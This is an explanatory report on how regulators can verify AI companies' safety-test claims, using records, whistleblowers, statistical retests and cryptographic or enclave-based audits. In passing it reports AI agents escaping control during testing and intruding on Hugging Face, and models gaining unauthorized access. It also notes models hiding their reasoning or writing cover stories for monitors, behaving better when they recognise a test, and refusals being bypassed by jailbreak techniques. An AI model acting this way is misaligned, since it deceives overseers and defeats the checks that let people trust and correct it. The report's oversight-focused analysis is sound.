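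All four cases concerned whether an AI product existed or worked as advertised. No SEC case up to early December 2026 is known to concern a safety evaluation, but the Nate case is a useful model for one. The authorities compared a rate that the company had presented as a measurement with what had happened in individual transactions. They could check a refusal rate against test logs in the same way, though deciding whether an answer was harmful would take more judgment than deciding whether a human had completed a purchase.

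### Warnings that promise nothing

Critics object that a company can describe its dangers to investors at length and change nothing. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to pay for safety, and notes that existential risk gets only a brief mention. Stanciuc's account of the political risks supports part of the criticism, because Anthropic warned that its views could attract hostile regulators but didn't promise to change course. Long warnings also protect a company against lawsuits, since investors who have read 90 pages of them will struggle to claim they weren't told about the risks.

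A company can be liable for a false statement about its actions even if it never promised to take them. Anthropic never had to commit to notifying the organizations its models broke into, but once it told investors that it had notified them, it could be liable if that was untrue. CNA's *As SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic plan blockbuster IPOs* (2026), a commentary by an academic, made the related point that a stock market listing would expose the AI developers to public market scrutiny for the first time.

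This answer works only for facts that a company must disclose or chooses to disclose. The statements that have drawn attention in Anthropic's filing include four break-ins, a training delay and a threshold, but no failure rate from a safety test. A careful lawyer would probably advise leaving out such a number, because a general admission that safeguards are incomplete carries far less legal risk than a claim that they work 99% of the time.

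SEC staff can counter that caution during their review by asking for the basis for a vague statement. In Anthropic's case, they could have asked for the forecasts behind its decision on the threshold. Other regulators cannot take part in that exchange, but they can base their own requests on the published facts. The FTC could demand the notices that Anthropic sent to the affected organizations, and the European Commission could ask for the logs of the sessions that lasted up to 34 hours.

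## Checking answers against records, witnesses and outside parties

A regulator can check many of a company's answers without examining the model. Some checks take an analyst an afternoon with a spreadsheet, while others take months of interviews and demands to outside firms, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones and follow up on anything that looks odd.

### Arithmetic and old statements

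Staff can most easily check whether an answer is internally consistent. Suppose the company in the sample claim adds that its model complied with 0.7% of the 200 requests about biological weapons. One harmful answer in 200 is 0.5% and two are 1%, so 0.7% is impossible. Staff can also check the running time. If each run took 90 seconds, ten ran at once and the test lasted two hours, the company had time for only 800 runs. Such errors usually have ordinary causes, such as a figure copied from another test, but they give staff a precise question to ask. These checks won't catch a company that lies carefully, because invented numbers can be consistent.

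Staff can then compare the answer with the company's system cards, advertising, share prospectus and answers to other authorities. They might find that the 2% limit was 1% in an earlier publication, or that the company gives different audiences different counts of its incidents. California made one such count public when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026, as announced in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The European Commission asked OpenAI for an incident count the same month and can now compare the two. The two authorities may define an incident differently, so a gap would not prove that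 OpenAI misled anyone, but OpenAI should be able to explain it.

The lawsuit relies on a comparison of this kind. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. By its own account, however, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, which is a point in California's favor. OpenAI could reply that it did monitor its tests and that the monitoring failed, so the exact wording of its assurances will matter.

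Stated hopes are hard to check in this way. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor. The contrast is awkward for OpenAI, but the scientist had stated an aim, and the company disclosed the problem itself. Comparing a company's statements also fails when it repeats the same false figure everywhere.

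### When the logs contain 1,400 runs

Original records take more work to check, but they can reveal results that a company left out. Suppose the regulator obtains the dated logs behind the 1% figure and counts 1,400 runs, although the company reported 1,000. The company may have dropped 400 runs because they made the model look bad, or it may have an innocent explanation, and each possibility should leave different evidence.

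| Innocent explanation | What the records should show if it is true |
|---|---|
| The software crashed and the testers repeated those runs | Error messages and no complete answers in the 400 |
| Engineers tried out the setup first | The 400 come before the main test, often with different settings |
| The folder also holds another test | Different requests or a different model version |
| The system logged some runs twice | Identical answers with identical times |
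| The company had always planned to leave some requests out | A written plan from before the first results |

If none of these fits, staff should grade the 400 missing answers. If they find four more failures, the total would be 14 in 1,400, still 1%, and the omission would hardly matter. With 18 more, the rate would be exactly 2% and no longer below the limit. With 25 more, it would be 2.5%. If the company had dropped runs at random, the chance of at least 25 of those 35 failures being among the 400 would be less than one in a million.

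Even that would not prove dishonesty. Harmful answers are often long and refusals short, so a time limit that cut off long answers would remove many of the failures without anyone intending it. The company might not know that its published figure was wrong.

Internal messages and release approvals can show what the company knew. If an engineer wrote "leave out the second batch, it puts us over" after seeing the grades, the innocent explanations would no longer be plausible. It would be nearly as damaging if the executive who approved the release had received a memo with the 2.5% figure. The regulator should also check when someone first excluded the runs, because excluding them before grading is much less suspicious than excluding them afterward.

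But records have gaps. People delete logs or make decisions by phone, and a search can miss relevant files, as Anthropic's first search for incidents did. Logs are also better evidence of what a model did than of why. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites sources who say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

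The regulator also has to get the records. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the state had little it could use to check OpenAI's account of its tests.

### Witnesses and other people's files

Sworn testimony is useful for decisions that nobody wrote down. The regulator could separately question the engineer who ran the test, the person who supervised the grading and the executive who approved the release, asking each of them who dropped the 400 runs and when they found out. If their accounts conflict, at least one of them is mistaken or lying. According to Curi, the FTC planned to question top executives, but an executive may have seen only a summary slide. Testimony is least useful for catching honest errors, such as Anthropic's mistaken belief that its tests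 had no internet access.

Outside firms may hold records that the company can't alter. If a contractor graded the answers and charged for each one, its invoice would show whether it graded 1,000 or 1,400. A cloud provider's usage records might show more computing time than 1,000 runs needed, though they would be hard to interpret if the company was running other jobs at the same time. If the company tests on its own computers, there are no cloud provider records to check. An outside evaluator can supply its own copy of any results it received or produced, but it can't reveal runs that the company never showed it.

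Because an Article 91 request reaches only the model's provider, the European Commission depends on outsiders to come forward. The AI Office has set up a public complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that these companies can complain if a provider's technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity falls short. A customer that gets harmful answers far more often than 1% of the time might use this channel, although its users may send very different requests from those in the test. 高 also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, criticized the EU for learning of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

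### How Facebook's false answer came out

The WhatsApp merger case shows how a regulator proved that a technology company had given it a false answer. In February 2014, Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, a messaging service, for more than $19 billion. The European Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could link WhatsApp users to their Facebook accounts, because combining the two networks might strengthen Facebook's position against competitors.

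Facebook told the Commission twice in 2014 that it could not automatically and reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts, first in the August form notifying the deal and again on September 23 in answer to a request for information. Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* explains that Facebook cited a technical obstacle: it identified users by a Facebook ID, while WhatsApp used phone numbers. Third parties disputed Facebook's claim, but the Commission accepted it and approved the deal on October 3. The Commission later explained that merger deadlines leave too little time for a thorough investigation, so it must be able to rely on what companies tell it.

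According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, written by the official who checks that such proceedings are fair, Facebook sent the Commission a paper about planned product improvements on June 30, 2016. The improvements relied on a form of matching that Facebook described as "not widely available in 2014". That wording left open the possibility that the matching already existed in 2014, which was hard to reconcile with Facebook's earlier answers.

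Four weeks later, the Commission issued a binding demand for information and told Facebook that it might have supplied misleading answers. Facebook replied on August 3 and handed over internal documents on August 8 and 12. Later that month, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. The Commission sent two more requests and then issued its formal objections on December 20. In March 2017, Facebook admitted that its information had been incorrect or misleading and that it had been negligent.

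The Commission fined Facebook €110 million on May 18, 2017. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and Facebook staff knew it. The Commission counted the form and the later reply as two separate infringements. Facebook said the errors were not intentional, but the Commission found them "at least negligent". The merger approval remained in force because the Commission had also considered in 2014 what would happen if matching were possible and had found no threat to competition.

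The Commission discovered Facebook's false reply because a new statement contradicted an old one, and it then demanded internal documents. It could have demanded them in 2014, when third parties were already contradicting Facebook. The paper that exposed the false reply came 21 months after it, and the fine almost 11 months after that. An AI company might have replaced its model several times by then. Facebook also had a business reason to reveal the truth, since it wanted to launch the feature it had said was impossible. A company that understates its model's failure rate may never have a reason to publish the true one.

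### What insiders can add

An employee who saw colleagues drop the 400 runs could tell a regulator which folder to ask for. The AI Office opened a channel for such reports at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says they can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. The AI Office could therefore ask an anonymous source for the folder's name and then request its contents from the company under Article 91. Contractors can also give the Office information that it has no power to make their firms disclose.

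For the channel's first eight months, people who used it had no protection under the AI Act if their employer retaliated. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged this gap. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects them starting August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). EU employment protections are unlikely to apply to an engineer in San Francisco.

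California's SB 53 is more useful to the engineer. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee who reports such a statement to the authorities is protected from retaliation. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the 1,000 requests were about biological weapons, she could report the missing runs to the attorney general, but if they were about everyday fraud, she would probably have to rely on an older law that protects reports of other violations, such as false advertising.

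Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law, though it is unclear exactly who these employees are. Under the text of the law on FindLaw, once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, which makes retaliation cases easier to win. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, so a large developer has more to fear from the employee's own lawsuit. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators from retaliation, although AI companies often rely on contractors for safety tests.

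SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help an investigator establish what the company's leaders knew about a disputed test and when.

No employee or leaked document is known to have proved an AI company's published test result false in 2025 or 2026. The internal Meta chatbot rules that Reuters obtained in 2025 covered what the company allowed, not what its tests had found. Mills reports that more than two dozen sources described doubts among OpenAI and Anthropic employees about whether the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The employees' doubts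 don't contradict a particular published figure, but they would be a good subject for sworn testimony.

Two disputes over dismissals may discourage others from speaking. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which a former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which they deny. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Koch. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. If he is right, this should worry regulators, who may need those organizations to check OpenAI's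 answers. SB 53 might not have helped him, because its list of people employees can safely report to does not include outside evaluators.

### Honest records of a bad test

The company could pass every check without lying or hiding anything, and the 1% could still be weak evidence of the model's safety. The numbers could add up, the log could contain exactly 1,000 runs, nobody might have raised doubts in internal messages, the engineer could swear to the result and the contractor's invoice could match, even though most of the requests were crude and the testers tried each one only once. An expert who read the requests might well spot the weakness, but someone would have to run a harder test to find out how often the model would comply with better ones, because she could not work that out from the files.

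## Repeating the company's tests

In a retest, a regulator or someone it appoints repeats a company's evaluation. The European Commission can order one under the AI Act, and any authority can send requests to a public chatbot as an ordinary customer. For the sample claim, a regulator could find out whether the model complies with about 1% of requests like the company's, and how often it complies with harder ones.

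### From the published claim to a second result

Before testing begins, the regulator should write down the model version, the kinds of request, the number of attempts at each, the definition of compliance and the 2% limit. It should ask the company to confirm these details, and it should save a dated copy of the published claim because companies sometimes revise their figures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that AI companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible but leave companies free to make them.

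The regulator should also decide in advance how many runs it will do. If it checked the count every 50 runs and stopped as soon as the result looked bad, it would accuse honest companies too often.

Next, the testers have to make sure they have the right model. The company can identify the version by its hash, and the testers can send the same harmless questions to that version and the public one to see whether the answers differ. Independent testers also need to keep access to a version after newer ones replace it, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A model can change a lot before release. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, found that OpenAI's released o3 model did significantly worse than the preview it had tested in December 2024, The Decoder reported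 in *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

The original prompts, settings and scoring rules usually have to come from the company, because public reports leave out too much. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed for a rerun was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported on the same model and test, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal, also asks developers to list the languages they tested, which matters for refusals because a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in another language.

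Once the testers have the scoring rules, they can regrade the company's saved answers without access to the model. Small changes in scoring can have large effects. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", Meta's Llama 4 Scout model rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

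The testers then need requests that the company has never seen. Its model could have been trained to refuse the original 1,000, either deliberately or because they slipped into the training data. Tests written by outsiders can have the same weakness. The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, partly with OpenAI's money. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the questions it could see, but if it did, only the 50 unseen questions could help reveal it.

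New requests must also be about as hard as the old ones. The regulator can have specialists write them to the company's specification, then send the old and new sets to several other companies' models. If those models comply equally often with both, the new set is probably no harder.

In the first round, the testers should use the same prompts, tools and number of attempts as the company, and try stronger attacks only afterwards. If they changed the requests and the methods of attack at once, they wouldn't know which change had produced the extra failures. They should mix old and new requests in random order, save every answer and have two people grade each one without knowing which set it came from. If the model again fails on 1% of the old requests but on 3% of the new ones, the company's list may have been too familiar to it. If it fails on 3% of both, the testers should first check the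 model version, the settings and the grading.

### How much access the testers need

Much of the current debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside testers of leading private models mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could send requests and read the answers. "White-box" access also lets testers examine and change the model's internals, including its weights, and "grey-box" access lies in between. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

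They argued that a model can receive so many possible requests that black-box testers have to guess where it might fail. White-box testers can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the answer, and use software to search for wording that gets past the model's refusals. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to bring out harmful abilities it normally doesn't show. A developer that knows the black-box tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

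Not everyone accepts that testers need access to a system's internals. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, according to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also notes that it carries less risk than deeper access and that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

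That second advantage matters for the sample claim because the 1% describes the model's answers. If a fine-tuned copy complied with 60% of the requests, the 1% could still be true of the version the company tested. But if the company had claimed that its model was *unable* to help anyone build a biological weapon, the fine-tuned copy could disprove that claim.

| Step | Least access needed | What deeper access adds |
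|---|---|---|
| Confirm the version | Black-box access to the tested and public versions | The model's files, to compute the hash |
| Regrade the old answers | Saved answers and scoring rules | Graders' notes and earlier versions of the rules |
| Repeat the old requests | The requests, the settings and black-box access to the tested version | The company's test software |
| Send fresh requests | Black-box access | The specification for the original requests |
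| Estimate rare failures | Black-box access and many runs | The probability the model gives to each possible next word |
| Exceed the company's elicitation | Rewording and repeated attempts | Fine-tuning and automated white-box attacks |
| Explain a difference | The company's logs | Internal messages and interviews with staff |

Testers can need far fewer runs if they can see a model's word probabilities. If a model almost always refuses a request, testers might have to send the request a thousand times to see one harmful answer. With grey-box access, they can read how likely the model is to begin its answer with something other than a refusal. This is only a rough guide, since a model may refuse at first and comply later in the same answer.

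Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. A retest spans these levels because it needs little more than black-box access to the model, but also the full test reports and transcripts, which belong to the highest level. At the lowest level, a company might give only a yes-or-no assurance. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

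Outside testers are often short of time as well. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Software can send thousands of requests in a week, but testers would struggle to write good new requests, grade the answers and investigate odd results.

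Even testers with good access could be deceived if the company gave them a different model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

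### Nine failures in 300

Suppose the testers send 300 new requests once each, using the company's prompts and scoring rules, and find 9 harmful answers. The harmful-answer rate is then 3%, three times the published rate and above the company's 2% limit.

If the true rate were 1%, the testers would find three failures on average, and the probability of finding nine or more would be about 0.004. But the company's 1% is also an estimate. The two tests together produced 19 failures in 1,300 runs, and the retest accounted for 23% of the runs but 9 of the failures. If the underlying rate were the same in both tests, the probability that at least 9 of the 19 failures would occur in the retest would be about 0.02. The regulator therefore has good reason to doubt the 1% figure and ask the company to explain the difference.

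The regulator has much weaker evidence that the company exceeded its limit. If the true rate were 2%, nine or more failures would still occur about 15% of the time. The 95% range for the retest alone runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%, which includes 2%. The testers would have needed 11 failures to conclude, at the usual 5% level, that the rate was above 2%. Combining the two tests gives a rate of 1.5%, but this assumes they measured the same thing, which the regulator doubts.

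A test of 300 runs is too small to settle the question. Even if the true rate were 3%, it would produce 11 or more failures less than a third of the time. To tell 3% from 2% reliably, the testers need about 1,400 runs:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 1,400

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the true rate is exactly 2%. The 0.842 gives the testers an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 3%. On average, they would find 28 failures if the true rate is 2% and 42 if it is 3%. They should plan these runs as a new test rather than adding to the 300 until the result is clear.

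A retest with no failures still leaves some uncertainty about the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 150 clean runs suggest a rate below about 2%, and 300 suggest a rate below about 1%. In its first search, Anthropic found that a model gained unauthorized access at a rate of once in 23,500 runs. Showing that a model does so less often than that would take about 70,000 clean runs.

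These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the testers sent 30 requests ten times each, all nine failures could come from a single request, and the 300 runs would provide much less information than 300 different requests would. Grading errors could also add failures. If the graders wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful, they would add about three false failures, and nine failures would no longer be surprising even if the published failure rate of 1% were correct.

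### Published results that outsiders could not match

Developers' published scores can rarely be compared with an outsider's. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests in their collection. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. If a model could answer half of all questions of a certain kind, and two testers each gave it a different set of 100, their scores would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time.

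In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, while most rival models scored around 2%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, given the model more computing power for each problem or tested it on a different set of problems (an earlier version of the test had 180, and Epoch's had 290). OpenAI had also tested a prerelease version. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, who said when announcing the score that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had therefore disclosed part of the explanation, but a reader who remembered only the 25% would have expected too much of the product.

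Meta submitted an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. That version ranked second. The standard model came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder. The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, and fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was customized. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighboring models often had very close scores. Meta denied training its models on test questions.

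OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a more recent example. The ARC Prize Foundation measured a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, using its standard harness (the software and tools through which a model works on a task). With OpenAI's harness, the foundation measured 99.9% (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Both results are correct, but the higher one measures the model and OpenAI's harness together.

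OpenAI also changed several figures in its announcement of Astra. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and then returned to 4.2%. OpenAI also raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later considered going back to 5.5% because the higher score came from a setting customers couldn't buy. The company said most results vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that companies can also rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. They said OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

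All these examples except the hallucination rate are tests of ability, in which companies benefit from getting the highest scores they can. In a test of harmful requests, a company looks better if its testers don't try very hard, so a regulator should expect errors in the opposite direction, with the company finding too few harmful answers.

### When a different result is a misstatement

A retest that gives a different number does not by itself prove that the company misstated its figure. The testers might have found 9 failures in 300 requests because they tried each request three times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing a failure, about 3% of the requests would produce at least one (1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%). The company's figure for single attempts and the regulator's figure for three attempts would then both be correct.

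The regulator should therefore first try to reproduce the figure under the company's exact conditions. If it gets about 1%, it should compare those conditions with the company's public wording. It would be accurate to say "The model complied with 1% of our test requests on the first attempt", but "Users who ask for harmful help get it 1% of the time" would be misleading if the company knew that users often try again.

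If the figure can't be reproduced under those conditions, the regulator should check whether chance, a different version or grading errors explain the difference before it suspects dishonesty. If none of them does, the company's records should show whether somebody removed bad results or changed the rules.

By this standard, the o3 case looks mostly like a difference in setup, because OpenAI mentioned the unusual computing settings. Meta's case is closer to a misstatement. Meta used the word "experimental", but a reader could easily have taken the ranking as evidence about the model it was releasing. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results.

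Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the AI company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the final days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed in the test when they revise a result. This would save a regulator much of the work of checking whether two scores measure the same thing.

### Testing without the company's help

Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, so a good result is more convincing if the test prompts look like ordinary use.

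Volkswagen designed the software in its diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to turn the pollution controls fully on only then. The cars would have passed the laboratory test even if regulators had repeated it many times. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and drove them on roads in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

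Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's air regulator tested them again and still found excessive emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. The EU added a road test to its approval process two years later.

An AI regulator can open ordinary accounts, or buy access from a cloud company that resells the model, and send requests that resemble real users' messages. If the model complies with 3% of these requests, but only 1% when testers use access the company has set up for them, the regulator should ask what differs between the two kinds of access.

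Ordinary accounts, however, give testers only the version on sale, with all its safeguards, and the company may block an account after a few harmful requests. Testers should record a block as part of the result, because it would also stop some real attackers, though a determined one could open another account.

### Who can run a retest

The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is probably the most experienced government tester. It tests leading models before and after release and publishes Inspect, free software that records the settings, answers and scores of each test run. But it is not a regulator and depends on agreements with companies for early access. The FTC or the European Commission could learn from its methods but may not be able to get its confidential results.

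The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also works with companies by agreement. In 2025, it tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the center did not need the company's permission, and others can repeat the test on the same version. The FTC could ask the center to help retest a private American model, but the center might be reluctant because companies may share less with a partner that helps investigate them.

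The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three but limited capacity to use them. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the unit that oversees the most advanced models is small, and even fewer independent evaluators are qualified to test them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on the qualifications and independence that outside testers should have. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

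The AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled for months to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, The Next Web reports. When Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners, European authorities had very little insight into it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, Agence Europe reports. The Next Web says the Commission has promised a plan for secure access. Journalists have asked how the Commission would keep such a model from falling into the wrong hands, and it needs a good answer if it wants companies to trust it with unreleased models.

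A small team could retest the sample claim. Sending 1,400 requests costs little, and most of the expense is expert labor. If two specialists each spent ten minutes on every answer, grading would take about 467 hours. Three specialists sharing the work could finish in about 20 working days, not counting the time to write the requests. But a regulator that wanted to check dozens of claims, on subjects from biology to hacking, would need many more people.

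In a November 2026 open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain, the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the EU to build this kind of capacity. According to Uuk, they also want the EU to check companies' claims about computing power. They want the Commission to follow up its information requests with the AI Act's full range of measures, including its own evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. They argue that this would benefit European companies.

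Lawfare reports that Pour Demain had already recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI models by 2030. That is four times the number of AI Office staff who, according to the earlier Agence Europe report, worked on AI safety. AI companies will have replaced their current models many times by 2030, so for now the AI Office will probably have to choose a few important claims and hire outside experts to retest them.

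## Checking a test result without being given the model

In a retest, one side usually has to reveal a secret. If the regulator sends its new requests through the company's own service, the company can read them and train its next model to refuse them. If the company hands over the model instead, it has to trust the regulator to guard its most valuable asset. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just so that the test could stay secret. The two sides can sign contracts that forbid copying and logging, but neither can easily tell whether the other is complying.

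Cryptography offers partial solutions. The simplest methods already work for models of any size, but the most ambitious have only recently begun to work for models that people use.

### Hashes lodged before the test

A hash reveals any later change to a file, but nobody can feasibly work back from it to the file's contents. The company and the regulator can therefore each commit to what they will use without showing it:

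1. The company computes hashes of the model's files, the settings, the grading instructions and a dated note of its 2% limit, and sends them to the regulator.
2. The regulator sends the company a hash of its list of requests. It adds a long random number to the list first, because otherwise the company could hash its own guesses and look for a match.
3. During the test, software writes each run to a log, and each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. The company sends the regulator the latest hash every evening.
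4. If a dispute arises, each side shows its files to an expert both trust, who computes the hashes again.

Hashing is practical even for very large models. At one gigabyte per second, a computer needs about 17 minutes to hash a one-terabyte model, which has roughly a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) at one byte each.

These hashes, once lodged, would let the regulator prove it if the company in the sample claim cut 1,050 requests to 1,000 after seeing the answers, deleted 400 of its 1,400 logged runs, or changed its limit. But a hash shows only that a file existed and has not changed. The company could still lodge the hash of the model it sells, run the test on a more cautious model, and log that model's answers. It could also rehearse the test on a machine that keeps no log.

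### A test inside a sealed machine

Secure hardware can show that the answers came from the model. An enclave is a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. The chip also uses a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a record of the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature on this record, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's published certificates.

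*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to run a safety test this way. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test program and the requests. A fresh enclave starts and produces its attestation. After checking the attestation, the company sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted program and requests. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, program and requests. The statement then goes into a public log.

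A prototype on Amazon's cloud ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on the GPU. If the 1,000 answers in the sample claim averaged 300 tokens each, producing them all would take about 45 hours and cost about $17, which a regulator could easily afford.

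A bigger problem was that Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, against 58.9% for the original on the GPU, so a signed result for the compressed version doesn't show how the original would score. Results also varied by chance. The compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases inside the enclave, and in 2.0% and 1.7% in two runs outside it. With a 2% limit, the same model could have received a valid signed pass or a valid signed fail.

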